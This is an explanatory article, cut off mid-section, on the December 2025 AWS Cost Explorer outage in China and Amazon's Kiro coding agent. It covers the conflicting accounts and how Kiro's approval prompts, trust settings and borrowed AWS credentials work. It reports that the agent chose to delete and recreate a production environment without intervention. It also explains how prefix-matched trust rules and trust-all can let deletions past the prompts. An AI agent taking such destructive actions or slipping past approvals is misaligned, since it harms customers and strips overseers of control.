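# The December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer outage and Amazon's Kiro coding agent

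## AWS, Cost Explorer and Kiro before the outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, the tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, was down for about 13 hours for customers in mainland China. The outage drew wide attention in February 2026, when the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured permission and rejects the claim that AI caused it. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work itself, including running commands, whereas older assistants mostly suggested code for a person to use.

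### AWS Regions and the China division

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing power, storage, databases and hundreds of other services from data centres. Customers create, change and delete servers by sending requests over the internet. AWS earns 60 percent of Amazon's operating profits, according to Rosner-Uddin.

The data centres belong to Regions, the separate geographic areas in which AWS runs its services. Amazon counted 39 Regions in February 2026. AWS (2024) tells customers that every Region contains at least three groups of data centres, which have independent power supplies and are up to about 100 kilometres apart, and that Regions operate independently of one another with a few exceptions. A failure in one Region should therefore not spread to others. Data stored in one Region is not copied to another unless the customer arranges it.

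The two Regions in mainland China, Beijing and Ningxia, are even more isolated from the rest. AWS groups its Regions into partitions, and these two have a partition to themselves. Each partition has its own system for checking identities and permissions, and login details from one do not work in another; AWS's *Partitions* describes the result as a "hard boundary". Local companies operate the Chinese Regions, Beijing Sinnet Technology in Beijing and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) in Ningxia, and customers need a separate Chinese account to use either, according to AWS China's *Amazon Services by Region*. Customers sign their contracts with these operators, and AWS supplies the operators with technology and expertise. Neither Region connects directly to the backbone network that AWS uses to link its data centres elsewhere.

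This separation kept problems in the Chinese partition from spreading to customers in Europe or America. It also means that the person or program that changed Cost Explorer in China needed permissions valid in that partition, at least if Amazon's engineers work under the rules AWS publishes for customers.

### What Cost Explorer does and where it runs

AWS bills customers in China each month for the services they have used. The amount can vary widely because every extra server or stored file adds to it. Cost Explorer lets customers see what they are spending money on before the invoice arrives. It covers up to the last 12 months and forecasts the next three, according to AWS China's *Billing and Payment*. Customers can view the data on screen or query it with their own software. The detail ranges from a month's total to the number of times per day that a program wrote to a particular kind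 of database table, an example from AWS China's *Using the Amazon Cost Explorer API*. The tool also recommends ways to save money, such as moving to a better-sized server. It suits finance staff responsible for a company's cloud budget and engineers whose choices affect the bill.

When Cost Explorer is down, those people can't use it to check their spending. An engineer can't see there whether a change made yesterday doubled the daily cost, and software that queries the tool gets errors. The customer's own servers and data are not affected. AWS designs servers to keep running even if the systems that create and delete them fail, and Cost Explorer only reports on servers. Amazon says the December outage did not affect computing, storage or databases.

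Customers can also track their costs in other ways. AWS China describes a separate page for bills, a budgeting service that alerts them when spending passes a limit, and detailed usage reports they can have delivered to their own storage. These should have kept working if, as Amazon maintains, only Cost Explorer failed. Losing Cost Explorer for thirteen hours is a nuisance for a company that pays monthly, though a longer outage would matter more to a company whose costs were running out of control.

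How many customers lost the tool depends on where it runs. Cost Explorer serves customers of both Chinese Regions from Ningxia alone. AWS China's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) lists the tool's service endpoints, the network addresses to which requests go, in Ningxia at launch. AWS China's service table, updated on 28 February 2026, still lists Cost Explorer under Ningxia but not Beijing, so the arrangement was presumably the same in December. AWS also includes Cost Explorer in a general list of services available in only one Region, so the arrangement is not specific to China.

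A failure in Ningxia can therefore make Cost Explorer unavailable to every AWS customer in mainland China, including a company whose servers are all in Beijing. Amazon has described the scope more narrowly. In its public reply to the Financial Times, it placed the disruption in one of 39 Regions, and a spokesperson told Palyekar and Sultan of Reuters that it affected a single service in one of the two mainland Regions. Corey Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the outage hit "Cost Explorer for an entire partition". Amazon is right that the failure was in one Region, but the documentation better supports Quinn's description of the scope, because Beijing had no Cost Explorer of its own.

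Amazon does not name the Region in its statements, so Ningxia is an inference from where the service runs. According to Rosner-Uddin, Amazon also said the outage affected "parts of mainland China", and a fault in only some of the data or servers behind the Ningxia address could have left some customers unaffected.

### Live systems and the rules for changing them

The production environment, or "production", is the live set of servers, databases and settings that serves customers. Programmers normally try a change on a test copy first. In the cloud, the parts of an environment can be created and deleted by sending requests. Deleting a test copy loses somebody an afternoon's work, but deleting production leaves customers without the service until someone rebuilds it.

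Many companies therefore limit their own engineers' access to production. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run any commands there (*AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*).

Permissions in AWS depend largely on roles. A role is an identity with a list of permitted actions, and any person or program that takes on the role can perform them. According to AWS China, the permission system compares each request with the stored identities and policies, then allows or denies it. The system checks only whether the role permits the action, so a permitted deletion goes through even if it is a bad idea.

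The principle of least privilege holds that an identity should have only the permissions its task needs. This guards against honest mistakes as well as deliberate misuse. When Amazon blames the outage on a "misconfigured role", it means in effect that the role gave its user the wrong permissions.

Peer review is another kind of check, in which a second person must approve a change before anyone makes it. Some charities similarly require two signatures on a large cheque, because a treasurer who is allowed to spend the money can still add a zero by accident. A company can have either sound roles or peer review without the other, and one may stop an action that the other misses.

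A postmortem is an engineering team's written analysis of an incident, its causes and the fixes. Amazon calls its version a Correction of Error (COE). The company has used the process for more than two decades and says it applies whether or not customers were affected. Rosner-Uddin reports that Amazon posted a postmortem on the Cost Explorer outage internally. That document probably contains answers to many of the questions that outsiders still argue about.

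### Kiro

Amazon released a preview of Kiro on 14 July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) describes it as a development environment, a program in which software engineers write and test code, with built-in AI agents. Amazon presented Kiro as an advance on "vibe coding", in which a person tells an AI in ordinary English what they want, looks at the result, and keeps prompting until the code seems to work.

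In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh, who were in charge of the product at AWS, argued that this approach leaves decisions undocumented. The model makes assumptions along the way, the requirements are vague, and it is hard to tell whether the finished program meets them. They proposed written specifications as the solution. In their example, the owner of an online craft shop types "Add a review system for products". Kiro first turns this into requirements that customers be able to write, view, filter and rate reviews, each with conditions that the finished feature must meet. It then reads the shop's existing code and drafts a technical design, including the layout of the database. Finally, it lists the tasks in a workable order, each linked to a requirement, and the developer can start them one at a time and check the results.

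Swaminathan and Singh pitched Kiro as a tool for building software that could turn prototypes "into production systems", by which they meant code good enough for real use. A specification tells the agent what to write and gives a person something to check the result against. It does not by itself limit which commands the agent can run on a live system. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that the method suits new projects better than fixes to existing software. Kiro gained a specification format for bug fixes on 18 February 2026, two months after the outage. Developers can also skip the specification and make one-off requests in Kiro's chat window.

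Kiro left preview in November 2025, a few weeks before Cost Explorer went down. Swaminathan and Ilinca's *Kiro is generally available* also announced a version for the terminal, the text window in which engineers type commands. This version can read and write files on the user's machine, run commands and call the interfaces of other software. Engineers commonly manage cloud servers from a terminal, so an agent working in one can change live systems if it has permission.

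Both Amazon's engineers and its customers use Kiro. Rosner-Uddin reports that the engineers had earlier relied on Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helped them write code. AWS has since started to retire Q Developer for customers too. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, new sign-ups ended on 15 May 2026, and support for its editor plugins and paid subscriptions ends on 30 April 2027. In the announcement, AWS says it is making the change because developers now need more than code generation, and Kiro can plan, implement and verify changes across a whole codebase.

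### How a coding agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model at its centre only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program treats some of the model's output as instructions and carries them out, which lets the agent work with files and servers.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which can use the new information in its next response. The cycle stops when the model gives an answer without calling a tool. Bolin notes that an agent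 could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

Kiro works the same way. *Agent Loop*, a walk-through of the terminal version, follows a request to find and summarise the "TODO" notes that programmers have left for themselves in a project. On the first pass, the model calls a search command. The program runs the search and returns the matches, and on the second pass the model summarises them, 12 notes in four files.

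If the request is instead to repair a faulty service, the agent's first command might list the servers and its second might read an error log. The third might change a setting. If the change fails, the error message goes back to the model, which proposes a different fix. The agent may repeat this cycle of reading, planning and acting with no person following along. The basic cycle is the same whether a command searches files or deletes a database, because the model produces both commands as text for the surrounding program to execute.

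The program surrounding the model can limit Kiro by holding a command back until the user approves it, and in Kiro's terminal version this program also checks permissions. The other limit is the AWS role whose credentials Kiro uses. Kiro's *Privacy and security* says that Kiro runs in the user's environment and may have access to AWS credentials stored there. It recommends temporary credentials with suitable permissions and, for sensitive work, removing credentials when they aren't needed. If Kiro sends a command with an engineer's credentials, AWS receives the request under that engineer's identity and allows or denies it as if the engineer had typed the command.

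## What is known about the outage, and from whom

Almost everything public about the Cost Explorer outage comes either from the people who spoke to Rosner-Uddin of the Financial Times or from Amazon's replies to the resulting article. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report. This is not unusual for the company. The Stack found roughly one full public postmortem a year on AWS's page of past incidents. Most other articles retell the same two accounts, so their agreement on a detail found in neither account is weak evidence for it.

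### The Financial Times article and Amazon's replies

The article appeared late on 19 February 2026, about two months after the outage. Rosner-Uddin attributed the description of the outage to four unnamed people "familiar with the matter", without giving their jobs. The Stack calls all four Amazon employees, which is likely but goes further than the article's wording. The article's account of a second incident comes from multiple Amazon employees. One of them, a senior AWS employee, said the company had "already seen at least two production outages", a remark that also appears in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

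Four sources is a good number for a story like this, but it isn't clear how independent they were. Some may have worked on the recovery. Or all four may have read the same postmortem, so their agreement would show only that they relayed it accurately. That would still be fairly good evidence, since engineers write postmortems to find out what went wrong, not for the press.

Amazon commented to the Financial Times before it published its report, then emailed statements to Reuters and other outlets. On the afternoon of 20 February, Amazon published a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, a rebuttal that GeekWire called "unusually pointed". In all these responses, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, not AI.

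Amazon's public post and its statements to reporters overlap heavily, but it told reporters more. Only reporters were told that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default, which is not in the post.

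### The order of events

The outage began in mid-December 2025, and nobody has published the exact day. *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, gives 15 December, but an editor's note marks this as approximate because the reporting gives only mid-December. Amazon confirms the month.

According to the four sources, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Amazon refers to one engineer, so it is unclear how many people were involved. The senior AWS employee said of both incidents that the engineers "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and so conceded that an AI tool took part. It named Kiro in the title of its public post but never stated in the text that anyone was using it.

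According to the sources, Kiro then determined that the best course of action was to "delete and recreate the environment". TechTarget attributes this to a single anonymous source, while GeekWire and The Decoder attribute it to all four. The quoted words could be a source's own or come from the postmortem. "Environment" could mean everything that Cost Explorer ran on in China, or one component that the rest needed in order to work. The length of the outage suggests that the deletion went through, but nobody has reported whether Kiro recreated the environment or people had to rebuild the service.

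Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its public post, as TechTarget noted. It could easily have denied it there, since the post is a list of corrections that disputes the reported cause of the outage and the existence of a second event at AWS. The omission is some evidence that the deletion happened, though companies also leave things out of statements for legal or tactical reasons.

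*What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a 24 February column reposted on longform.social, opens by claiming that AWS had now confirmed for the first time that one of its AI systems deleted and recreated an environment. The columnist had interviewed an AWS spokesperson, so the confirmation may have come in that conversation. But the column doesn't quote AWS confirming this, and later in it the columnist complains that Amazon's public post left the point unconfirmed. The Financial Times's sources therefore remain the main evidence for the deletion. It probably did happen, since Amazon has corrected the newspaper on other points but not on this one.

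Rosner-Uddin reports that no second person had to approve the change in either incident, although Amazon would normally require such approval. Amazon has not responded to this directly, but it lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it introduced afterwards. It would have had little reason to introduce that rule if the rule had already applied to this engineer. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The Decoder also mentions staff training as a new measure.

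Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours, according to the four sources. Amazon later posted the internal postmortem about an outage of AWS's cost management features. Amazon did not mention the document in its public post, but it described its Correction of Error process as a way to learn from "any incident (just like this one)", which nearly confirms that such a document exists.

The table below lists each claim with its origin and Amazon's position on it.

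| Claim | Who made it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| The outage happened in mid-December 2025 | Rosner-Uddin's four sources | Confirms December, gives no day |
| It lasted 13 hours | The four sources | Calls it "brief", gives no figure |
| It affected Cost Explorer and no other service | Amazon | Its own claim |
| It affected one Region in mainland China | Amazon | Its own claim; does not name the Region |
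| Engineers let Kiro make changes | The four sources | Concedes to reporters that AI tools were involved |
| Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The four sources | Neither confirms nor denies it in public; longform.social reports a confirmation but does not quote one |
| The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Rosner-Uddin | Does not address it; has since made peer review mandatory |
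| Amazon posted an internal postmortem | Rosner-Uddin | Implies it, has not published the document |
| No customer inquired about the outage | Amazon | Its own claim |

The two accounts contradict each other less than the tone of Amazon's post suggests. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause, the scale and the second incident, but it has not offered a different sequence of events, such as one in which a person typed the deletion command.

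### The size of the outage

An Amazon spokesperson told Palyekar and Sultan that the event interrupted a single service, "not AWS generally". This is a fair complaint about the headline, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, which suggests that much of the internet went offline, but the article described an interruption to one system used by customers.

Amazon said in its public post that the outage affected one of its 39 Regions worldwide, and in emails to reporters that it affected one of its two Regions in mainland China. Both statements are consistent with Quinn's description that a whole partition lost Cost Explorer, because both Chinese Regions depend on Ningxia for it.

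The figure of 39 is accurate but of little use to customers. AWS runs Cost Explorer from very few places, so most of the 39 Regions have no Cost Explorer of their own to fail. If Cost Explorer failed for all of AWS's ordinary customers outside China, Amazon could again report that a single service had failed in one Region. The number of customers affected would be a better measure, but Amazon has not published it.

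Amazon's description of the outage as "brief" is harder to defend. Amazon has not disputed the 13 hours or given another duration, even in a post written to correct the newspaper's errors. Both descriptions could be honest if the four sources counted from the deletion to the complete repair and Amazon counted only the time during which most customers noticed a fault, but nothing Amazon has published shows that it counted this way. It would also help to know when the outage began. Thirteen hours from 8 a.m. in Beijing would have covered a full working day, whereas an outage that began in the evening would have been mostly over when finance staff arrived.

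Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Nobody outside the company can check this, but it is believable, because many customers open Cost Explorer only now and then, and one who found the page broken might have tried again the next day. Some customers may also have complained to the local operators that hold their contracts, and Amazon did not specify whether "we" in its statement includes those companies. The lack of inquiries is evidence that the outage did little harm, which fits what Cost Explorer does, but it has no bearing on how long the tool was down or why.

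### The second incident

Rosner-Uddin's article describes two incidents, the December outage and an earlier service disruption. Multiple Amazon employees told the newspaper that the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, the assistant Amazon's engineers used before Kiro. The article dates it only to "recent months". Fortune (2026) covers the separate outages of Amazon's retail site in March 2026.

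Amazon's comments on the earlier incident changed over about a day. When the Financial Times first asked, the company did not dispute that there had been two incidents. It said "both instances" were user error and the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its statement to The Decoder, Amazon said it had added safeguards "following these events", in the plural, although the rest of the statement concerns only Cost Explorer. Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false" in its public post. After GeekWire published its article on the post, an AWS spokesperson said the second event had taken place in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

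GeekWire's update shows that the post disputes only which part of Amazon the incident belonged to, though on its own the post sounds like a denial that anything else happened.

With that update, all of Amazon's statements can be true at once. If the incident happened in the retail business, it would have affected no customer-facing AWS service, and the newspaper would have been wrong to call it an AWS outage. Amazon could still regard both incidents as user error, and the plural "events" would also fit.

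The first comment is still an odd way to describe an incident outside AWS. A spokesperson who knew the incident was outside AWS would more naturally have said so at once, since that is a much better answer than "not customer facing". The original wording sounds more like a failure in one of AWS's internal systems. The press office may have learned more overnight, or it may have decided that "impacted AWS" doesn't cover internal systems. However, although the senior employee who spoke of "at least two production outages" works at AWS, "we" could have meant Amazon as a whole.

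A second incident very probably occurred, because Amazon's own comments presuppose it. The newspaper and the company disagree about whether it occurred at AWS, and neither has named the system that failed. The incident's date and length are also unknown, as is what Amazon Q Developer did. These gaps make it weak evidence about how often AI tools cause outages at Amazon. It is slightly better evidence about peer review, since Rosner-Uddin reports that the engineers worked without a second approval in that case too.

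### Details that later accounts added

Several well-known details of the story appear neither in Rosner-Uddin's article nor in Amazon's statements. One is that Kiro was fixing a bug. Docker, a company that sells tools for packaging and isolating software, writes that Kiro "looked at the bug" and decided that the cleanest fix was to delete the production environment. Other accounts call it a "minor bug", which makes the deletion look more absurd. The detail may have come from the senior employee's remark about letting the agent "resolve an issue". An issue could be a bug, but it could equally be a failed update or a server that had run out of space.

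Docker also states that "there was no confirmation prompt". This addition matters more, because Amazon stresses that Kiro prompts for confirmation before it acts unless the user has changed the settings. Docker may have inferred the lack of a prompt from the words "without intervention". Amazon has not disclosed whether there was one.

Quinn writes that Kiro carried out a "CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates and deletes groups of cloud resources from a template. Quinn gives no source, so his claim is best treated as an informed guess. He knows AWS well, and CloudFormation would be a natural tool for deleting and recreating an environment.

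Other accounts distort what the newspaper reported. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro normally requires two people to approve its changes. That confuses Amazon's rule for its engineers with Kiro's confirmation prompt, which requires approval only from the person using it. A reader would conclude that a product feature had failed or been switched off, but the newspaper described a missing company procedure. Gizmodo also attributes both incidents to Kiro and leaves out Amazon Q Developer. Palyekar and Sultan place both incidents in December, while other accounts of the same newspaper article place them in "recent months".

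Smaller errors in the coverage also change the account of what happened. The Stack describes Kiro as "pushing code to production", which would mean releasing new software rather than deleting what was there. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that the agent decided to erase the environment but omits the plan to recreate it, which makes a drastic repair look like simple destruction. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes an outage that "primarily impacted China", which implies that customers elsewhere were affected too. Amazon says the whole event was in mainland China.

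The AI Incident Database entry inherits some of these problems. Its editors created it in April 2026 from five reports: the articles in Gizmodo and Engadget, one in The Verge, a personal blog and Amazon's own post. They did not include the Financial Times article. The description carefully marks the disputed claims with "reportedly" or "allegedly". But the entry lists both Kiro and Cost Explorer as AI systems implicated in the incident, although Cost Explorer was the service that went down.

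The entry also has machine-assigned labels. The labels list AI as the entity responsible, describe the outcome as unintentional, and place the incident under "lack of capability or robustness". The entity label records who "is presented as the main cause" in the reports, and three of those five reports are news articles that retell the Financial Times story. The classification therefore shows how journalists framed the outage and is not an independent finding against Amazon. Nobody at the database had access to further evidence about the outage.

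### What is not public

Amazon could settle most of the open questions by releasing the postmortem. Until it does, the following are unknown:

- The task that the engineer gave Kiro. Engineers do sometimes delete a broken environment and rebuild it, and whether that was a reasonable idea here depends on what was wrong and on whether Kiro had any indication that the environment was live.
- The commands that Kiro ran. A single command can delete a whole group of resources in one go. A long series of smaller deletions would have given someone watching more time to step in.
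- The language model that Kiro was using. Models differ in how cautious they are with destructive commands, so the outage can't be counted for or against any particular one.
- The approval settings, and what passed between Kiro and the engineer. AWS would not tell the columnist on longform.social what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied. The spokesperson located the user error in the engineer's beliefs about the role and not in the approval of a request: "They thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had". This could mean that the engineer did approve something. The senior employee's "without intervention" points the other way, unless the engineer had given a general approval in advance.
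- The history of the role. Amazon has not explained which permissions it should have had, who set it up, or how long it had been wrong.
- The recovery. Nobody has reported who noticed the failure, how soon, or what then took 13 hours. If Kiro deleted only servers and settings, engineers with a good template could probably have rebuilt them much faster, so the long delay might mean that they also had to restore or reprocess billing data. It might equally mean that the alarm went off late.

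## How Kiro gets approval and permission to act

Amazon blames the outage on a role's permissions. Rosner-Uddin reported that no second person had to approve the change, and Docker wrote that there was no confirmation prompt. These statements concern three different controls: permissions that AWS enforces, a company rule that requires a second person's approval, and a prompt that the person using Kiro answers.

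### How each control handles a deletion

An AWS blog post on securing AI agents uses the example of `aws s3 rm`, a command that deletes a specified file from S3, AWS's storage service. Kiro presumably ran other commands in December, since an environment includes more than stored files, but the same controls apply to any deletion in AWS.

Peer review would come first, and the colleague reviewing the proposed change could ask whether anyone still needs the file. But Amazon's new rule covers "production access", which could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only that a colleague lets the engineer into production for a few hours. In the second case, the colleague might never see the deletion command, particularly if the agent comes up with it after the access is approved.

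Kiro then shows the engineer a prompt containing the command and waits. If the engineer rejects the command, nothing reaches AWS. The prompt doesn't show the command's consequences, so the engineer has to know what `rm` does and what the file is for.

AWS checks the role last. When the command runs, it sends AWS a request, and AWS checks whether the role has the `s3:DeleteObject` permission for the file. If it does, AWS deletes the file. Otherwise, AWS returns an error and leaves the file in place. The result is the same whether or not the engineer and a colleague approved the deletion.

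A mistake in one control therefore doesn't disable the others. Kiro still prompts an engineer for approval when their role is too broad, and turning off every prompt doesn't let it delete anything the role doesn't cover.

### Approval in the editor

In December 2025, Kiro's editor had two modes, Autopilot and Supervised. According to *Autopilot*, a Kiro documentation page dated 18 December, the default was Autopilot mode, in which the agent edited files immediately and worked through a task "without asking for approval at each step". The user could interrupt the agent, or inspect and undo its changes afterwards. In Supervised mode, Kiro paused after each turn in which it had edited files, and the user accepted or rejected the edits. Amazon recommended Supervised mode for new users and for critical or sensitive code.

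The undo button restores files on the user's machine, but it would not bring back a database the agent had deleted in the cloud.

Kiro needs separate approval to run shell commands, the kind engineers type in a terminal. The December page is confusing because it lists running commands among the actions Autopilot takes without approval at each step. AI Coding Tools' *Kiro Chat Complete Documentation*, an unofficial copy from before the outage, contains the same passage but also a rule that Kiro asks before running any command. The user can edit the command, reject it, run it once, or choose "Run and Trust", which also approves similar commands in future. Kiro's privacy documentation of August 2026 states that commands follow their own approval path in both modes, and that the modes differ in how the user reviews file edits. This was probably also true in December, since the command rule in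 the older copy makes no exception for Autopilot.

An engineer who switched to Supervised mode would therefore have done little to protect a live system. In May 2026, Amazon warned in Kiro's documentation that the mode is "not a security control".

The list of trusted commands, which Kiro runs without asking, matters more. Kiro's *Terminal integration*, dated June 2026, explains that Kiro checks only whether the start of a command matches a pattern on the list. If a user trusts `npm *`, which covers every command of a common package installer, Kiro will also run `npm install && docker build .`, even though the second command is unrelated. By the same logic, an engineer who trusted `aws *` to stop Kiro asking about harmless listings would also have trusted `aws s3 rm`, which deletes stored files. A user can trust every command by entering `*` alone.

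Users can also keep a denylist of text that always triggers a prompt, even in a trusted command. Amazon suggests nine entries, including `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but none of the nine would catch `aws s3 rm`. The copy from before the outage describes trusted patterns but no denylist, so Kiro may not have had one in December. It did have some built-in detection of dangerous commands. According to Kiro's 2025 changelog, these commands required manual review unless the user had explicitly trusted them.

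### Approval in the command-line version

Kiro's terminal version builds on the terminal version of Amazon Q Developer. It gives the agent separate tools, including ones for reading files, writing files and running shell commands. Another tool calls AWS directly. The model names a service and an operation and supplies the operation's details, and Kiro sends the request. The agent can delete something through either the shell tool or the AWS tool.

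Each tool is either trusted, so Kiro can use it without asking, or needs approval every time. According to the 2 December 2025 version of Kiro's *Built-in tools*, Kiro could read files without asking, but the write, shell and AWS tools needed approval by default. The 22 December version gives the same default for those three tools. The outage happened between the two versions, so there is little doubt that the public product had these defaults at the time.

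Users can loosen these defaults. When a prompt appears, they can allow the action once or trust the tool for the rest of the session, according to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* (January 2026). An engineer who trusts the shell tool so that Kiro can run tests also approves every later shell command in that session. Users can also write a settings file listing commands or AWS services that Kiro can use without asking. The AWS tool's setting applies to whole services, so allowing S3 would presumably let Kiro delete data there as well as list it.

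The broadest setting, "trust-all", removes the approval prompts for every tool. A user can type it during a session or add `--trust-all-tools` when starting Kiro. Kiro's *CLI commands*, dated 18 December 2025, gives an example that combines that option with a non-interactive mode, in which Kiro prints its response to a request without a conversation. That combination suits automated scripts, where nobody is there to answer approval prompts.

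Amazon advises against using trust-all in production. Kiro's *Security considerations* (June 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Kiro to "optimize my EC2 instances" (rented servers) and finds that it has shut down running ones. It also says users are responsible for everything Kiro does. The January page recommends requiring approval for the AWS tool when working with production resources. That advice uses the tool's name from Amazon Q Developer, so it probably predates the outage.

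Repeated approval prompts give people a reason to loosen the settings anyway. Zhu (2025), in *How to Persist Tool Permissions in Amazon Q Developer CLI*, complained that prompts interrupted the work and came back in every new session, even after repeated approvals in the same project. Zhu called trust-all dangerous and instead recommended custom agents, saved configurations that can list trusted tools. Kiro's terminal version also has custom agents, and in Kiro's launch post Amazon encouraged users to share them with their teams. An engineer could therefore run Kiro with approvals that a colleague had set up.

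Amazon has since made the controls more precise. A later version of Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* says that by May 2026 users could trust one exact command instead of the whole shell tool, and that Kiro warned them before turning on trust-all. Kiro's *Permissions*, which covers the system as of late 2026, describes rules that allow an action, deny it or make Kiro ask first. Kiro now splits joined commands and checks each part, which closes the gap in the `npm` example. Amazon has renamed Autopilot "Accept file changes" and added an option called "Approve for me", which lets a model approve routine actions instead of the user. The direct AWS tool remains only in Kiro's older 2.x terminal version.

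### Amazon's claim about the default

Amazon told reporters, as part of its defence, that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action". The table compares this claim with Kiro's documented defaults around the time of the outage.

| Action | Editor, in Autopilot | Command-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Does not ask | Does not ask |
| Change a project file | Does not ask | Asks |
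| Run a shell command | Asks | Asks |
| Delete a cloud resource | Asks, as for any shell command | Asks, through either the shell or the AWS tool |

Taken literally, Amazon's sentence is wrong, because an engineer who installs the editor and keeps the default settings gets an agent that rewrites files without asking. The wording is closer to the older description of Supervised mode, in which Kiro presented "each proposed action" and waited, but that mode was not the default.

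Amazon is right, though, about the kind of action that matters here. Both versions ask before running a command that could delete something in the cloud. The file edits are a minor exception in this case, because changing a file on an engineer's laptop doesn't affect production until a person or another command uploads it.

The larger weakness is that a default only describes Kiro before a user changes its settings. Amazon has not disclosed how this engineer had configured Kiro, or whether its engineers use the same version as its customers.

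### Borrowed credentials

When Kiro sends AWS a request with an engineer's credentials, AWS treats it as the engineer's own. The credentials are typically temporary keys that AWS issues when the engineer takes on a role. Programs on the engineer's machine sign their requests with these keys, and AWS uses the signature to identify the role. According to a Kiro Community guide to the terminal version of Amazon Q Developer, the tool has no permissions of its own and relies on whatever credentials the user has set up. If the agent deletes something, AWS's logs therefore record the deletion under the engineer's role and session.

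In September 2025, AWS (2025) described labels that Amazon Q Developer attaches to its terminal requests so that companies can distinguish them from requests made by hand. If Kiro's terminal version kept the labels, Amazon could probably use its logs to identify which requests came from the agent in December. The labels restrict an agent only if a company writes a rule that uses them, for example to let the agent read data but not change it. AWS has since added other ways to distinguish agents from people.

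Without such a rule, the agent gets all of the engineer's permissions. AWS explains in its blog post that this is risky because companies often give engineers broad permissions and rely on their judgement. An administrator may be able to delete every file in the company's storage, but recognises which ones are in use. An agent with the same role may wrongly conclude that busy production data is unused and that deleting it would save money. It can also make thousands of requests in seconds. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, whatever its task.

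At Amazon, Kiro seems to have acted with the permissions of the engineer using it. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, as Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also reports. An agent gets the operator's permissions if nobody creates a separate role for it.

If the agent counts as an extension of the engineer, the engineer's approval of a deletion the agent proposed does not satisfy a peer review rule that requires a second person's approval. Only one person has considered the change, although it can look as though two parties have.

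### Three scenarios for the deletion

A broad role explains why AWS carried out the deletion but not why Kiro sent the command, because in Kiro's documented design, whether it asks for approval does not depend on the role.

If Kiro did send the deletion and its prompts worked as documented, then either the engineer approved the action when prompted, someone had already trusted the command or tool, or the engineer was using a mode or an internal version of Kiro without prompts. These are inferences from the documentation. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources have publicly described what happened at this step.

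If the engineer approved the command, they may not have expected it to delete production. The command might have run a script, and the prompt could have shown only the script's name, not the deletions inside it. Or the engineer might have understood the command but expected AWS to refuse it, which would fit the AWS spokesperson's explanation that the engineer believed the role had narrower permissions than it did. Someone who thinks a role can't change production has less reason to read each prompt carefully.

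In the prior-trust scenario, Kiro would have asked about some actions but not the deletion. The engineer might have trusted the shell tool earlier for an unrelated step, or used a shared configuration without checking which tools it marked as trusted. Either choice would have allowed the deletion before anyone knew Kiro would propose it.

Kiro can act without asking for approval under trust-all, with an asterisk on the editor's list of trusted commands, or in any internal version that Amazon built to run unattended. Amazon also offers customers an autonomous Kiro agent, but according to Kiro's *Changelog* (2026) it runs in isolated sandboxes, so it is unlikely to have deleted a live service.

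There is too little evidence to tell which of the three scenarios occurred. The senior AWS employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the prior-trust and no-prompt scenarios better, but the employee was describing two incidents at once and might have used it loosely for an engineer who approved whatever Kiro proposed. The engineer's mistaken belief about the role fits all three, because a person who thinks a role is harmless may also be more willing to turn prompts off.

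A fault in Kiro is another possibility, though Amazon attributes the error to the user. According to Kiro's changelog, Amazon fixed a flaw in the editor in 2025 that could let malicious commands run in PowerShell, a Microsoft command-line program, without the user's confirmation. Nothing public suggests that a similar flaw contributed to the December outage.

Amazon may be able to tell which scenario is correct from a saved chat. According to Kiro's December documentation, its terminal version saves every chat session automatically, so if the engineer was using that version, the conversation that led to the deletion was probably still on the machine afterwards.

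## Amazon's view: a misconfigured role, not an AI failure

Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role. Regardless of how the deletion got past Kiro's approval prompts, the request still had to pass AWS's permission check, and the role's permissions allowed it. The company called this "user error, not AI error" in replies quoted by Engadget, and "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in its statement to The Stack.

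### The argument

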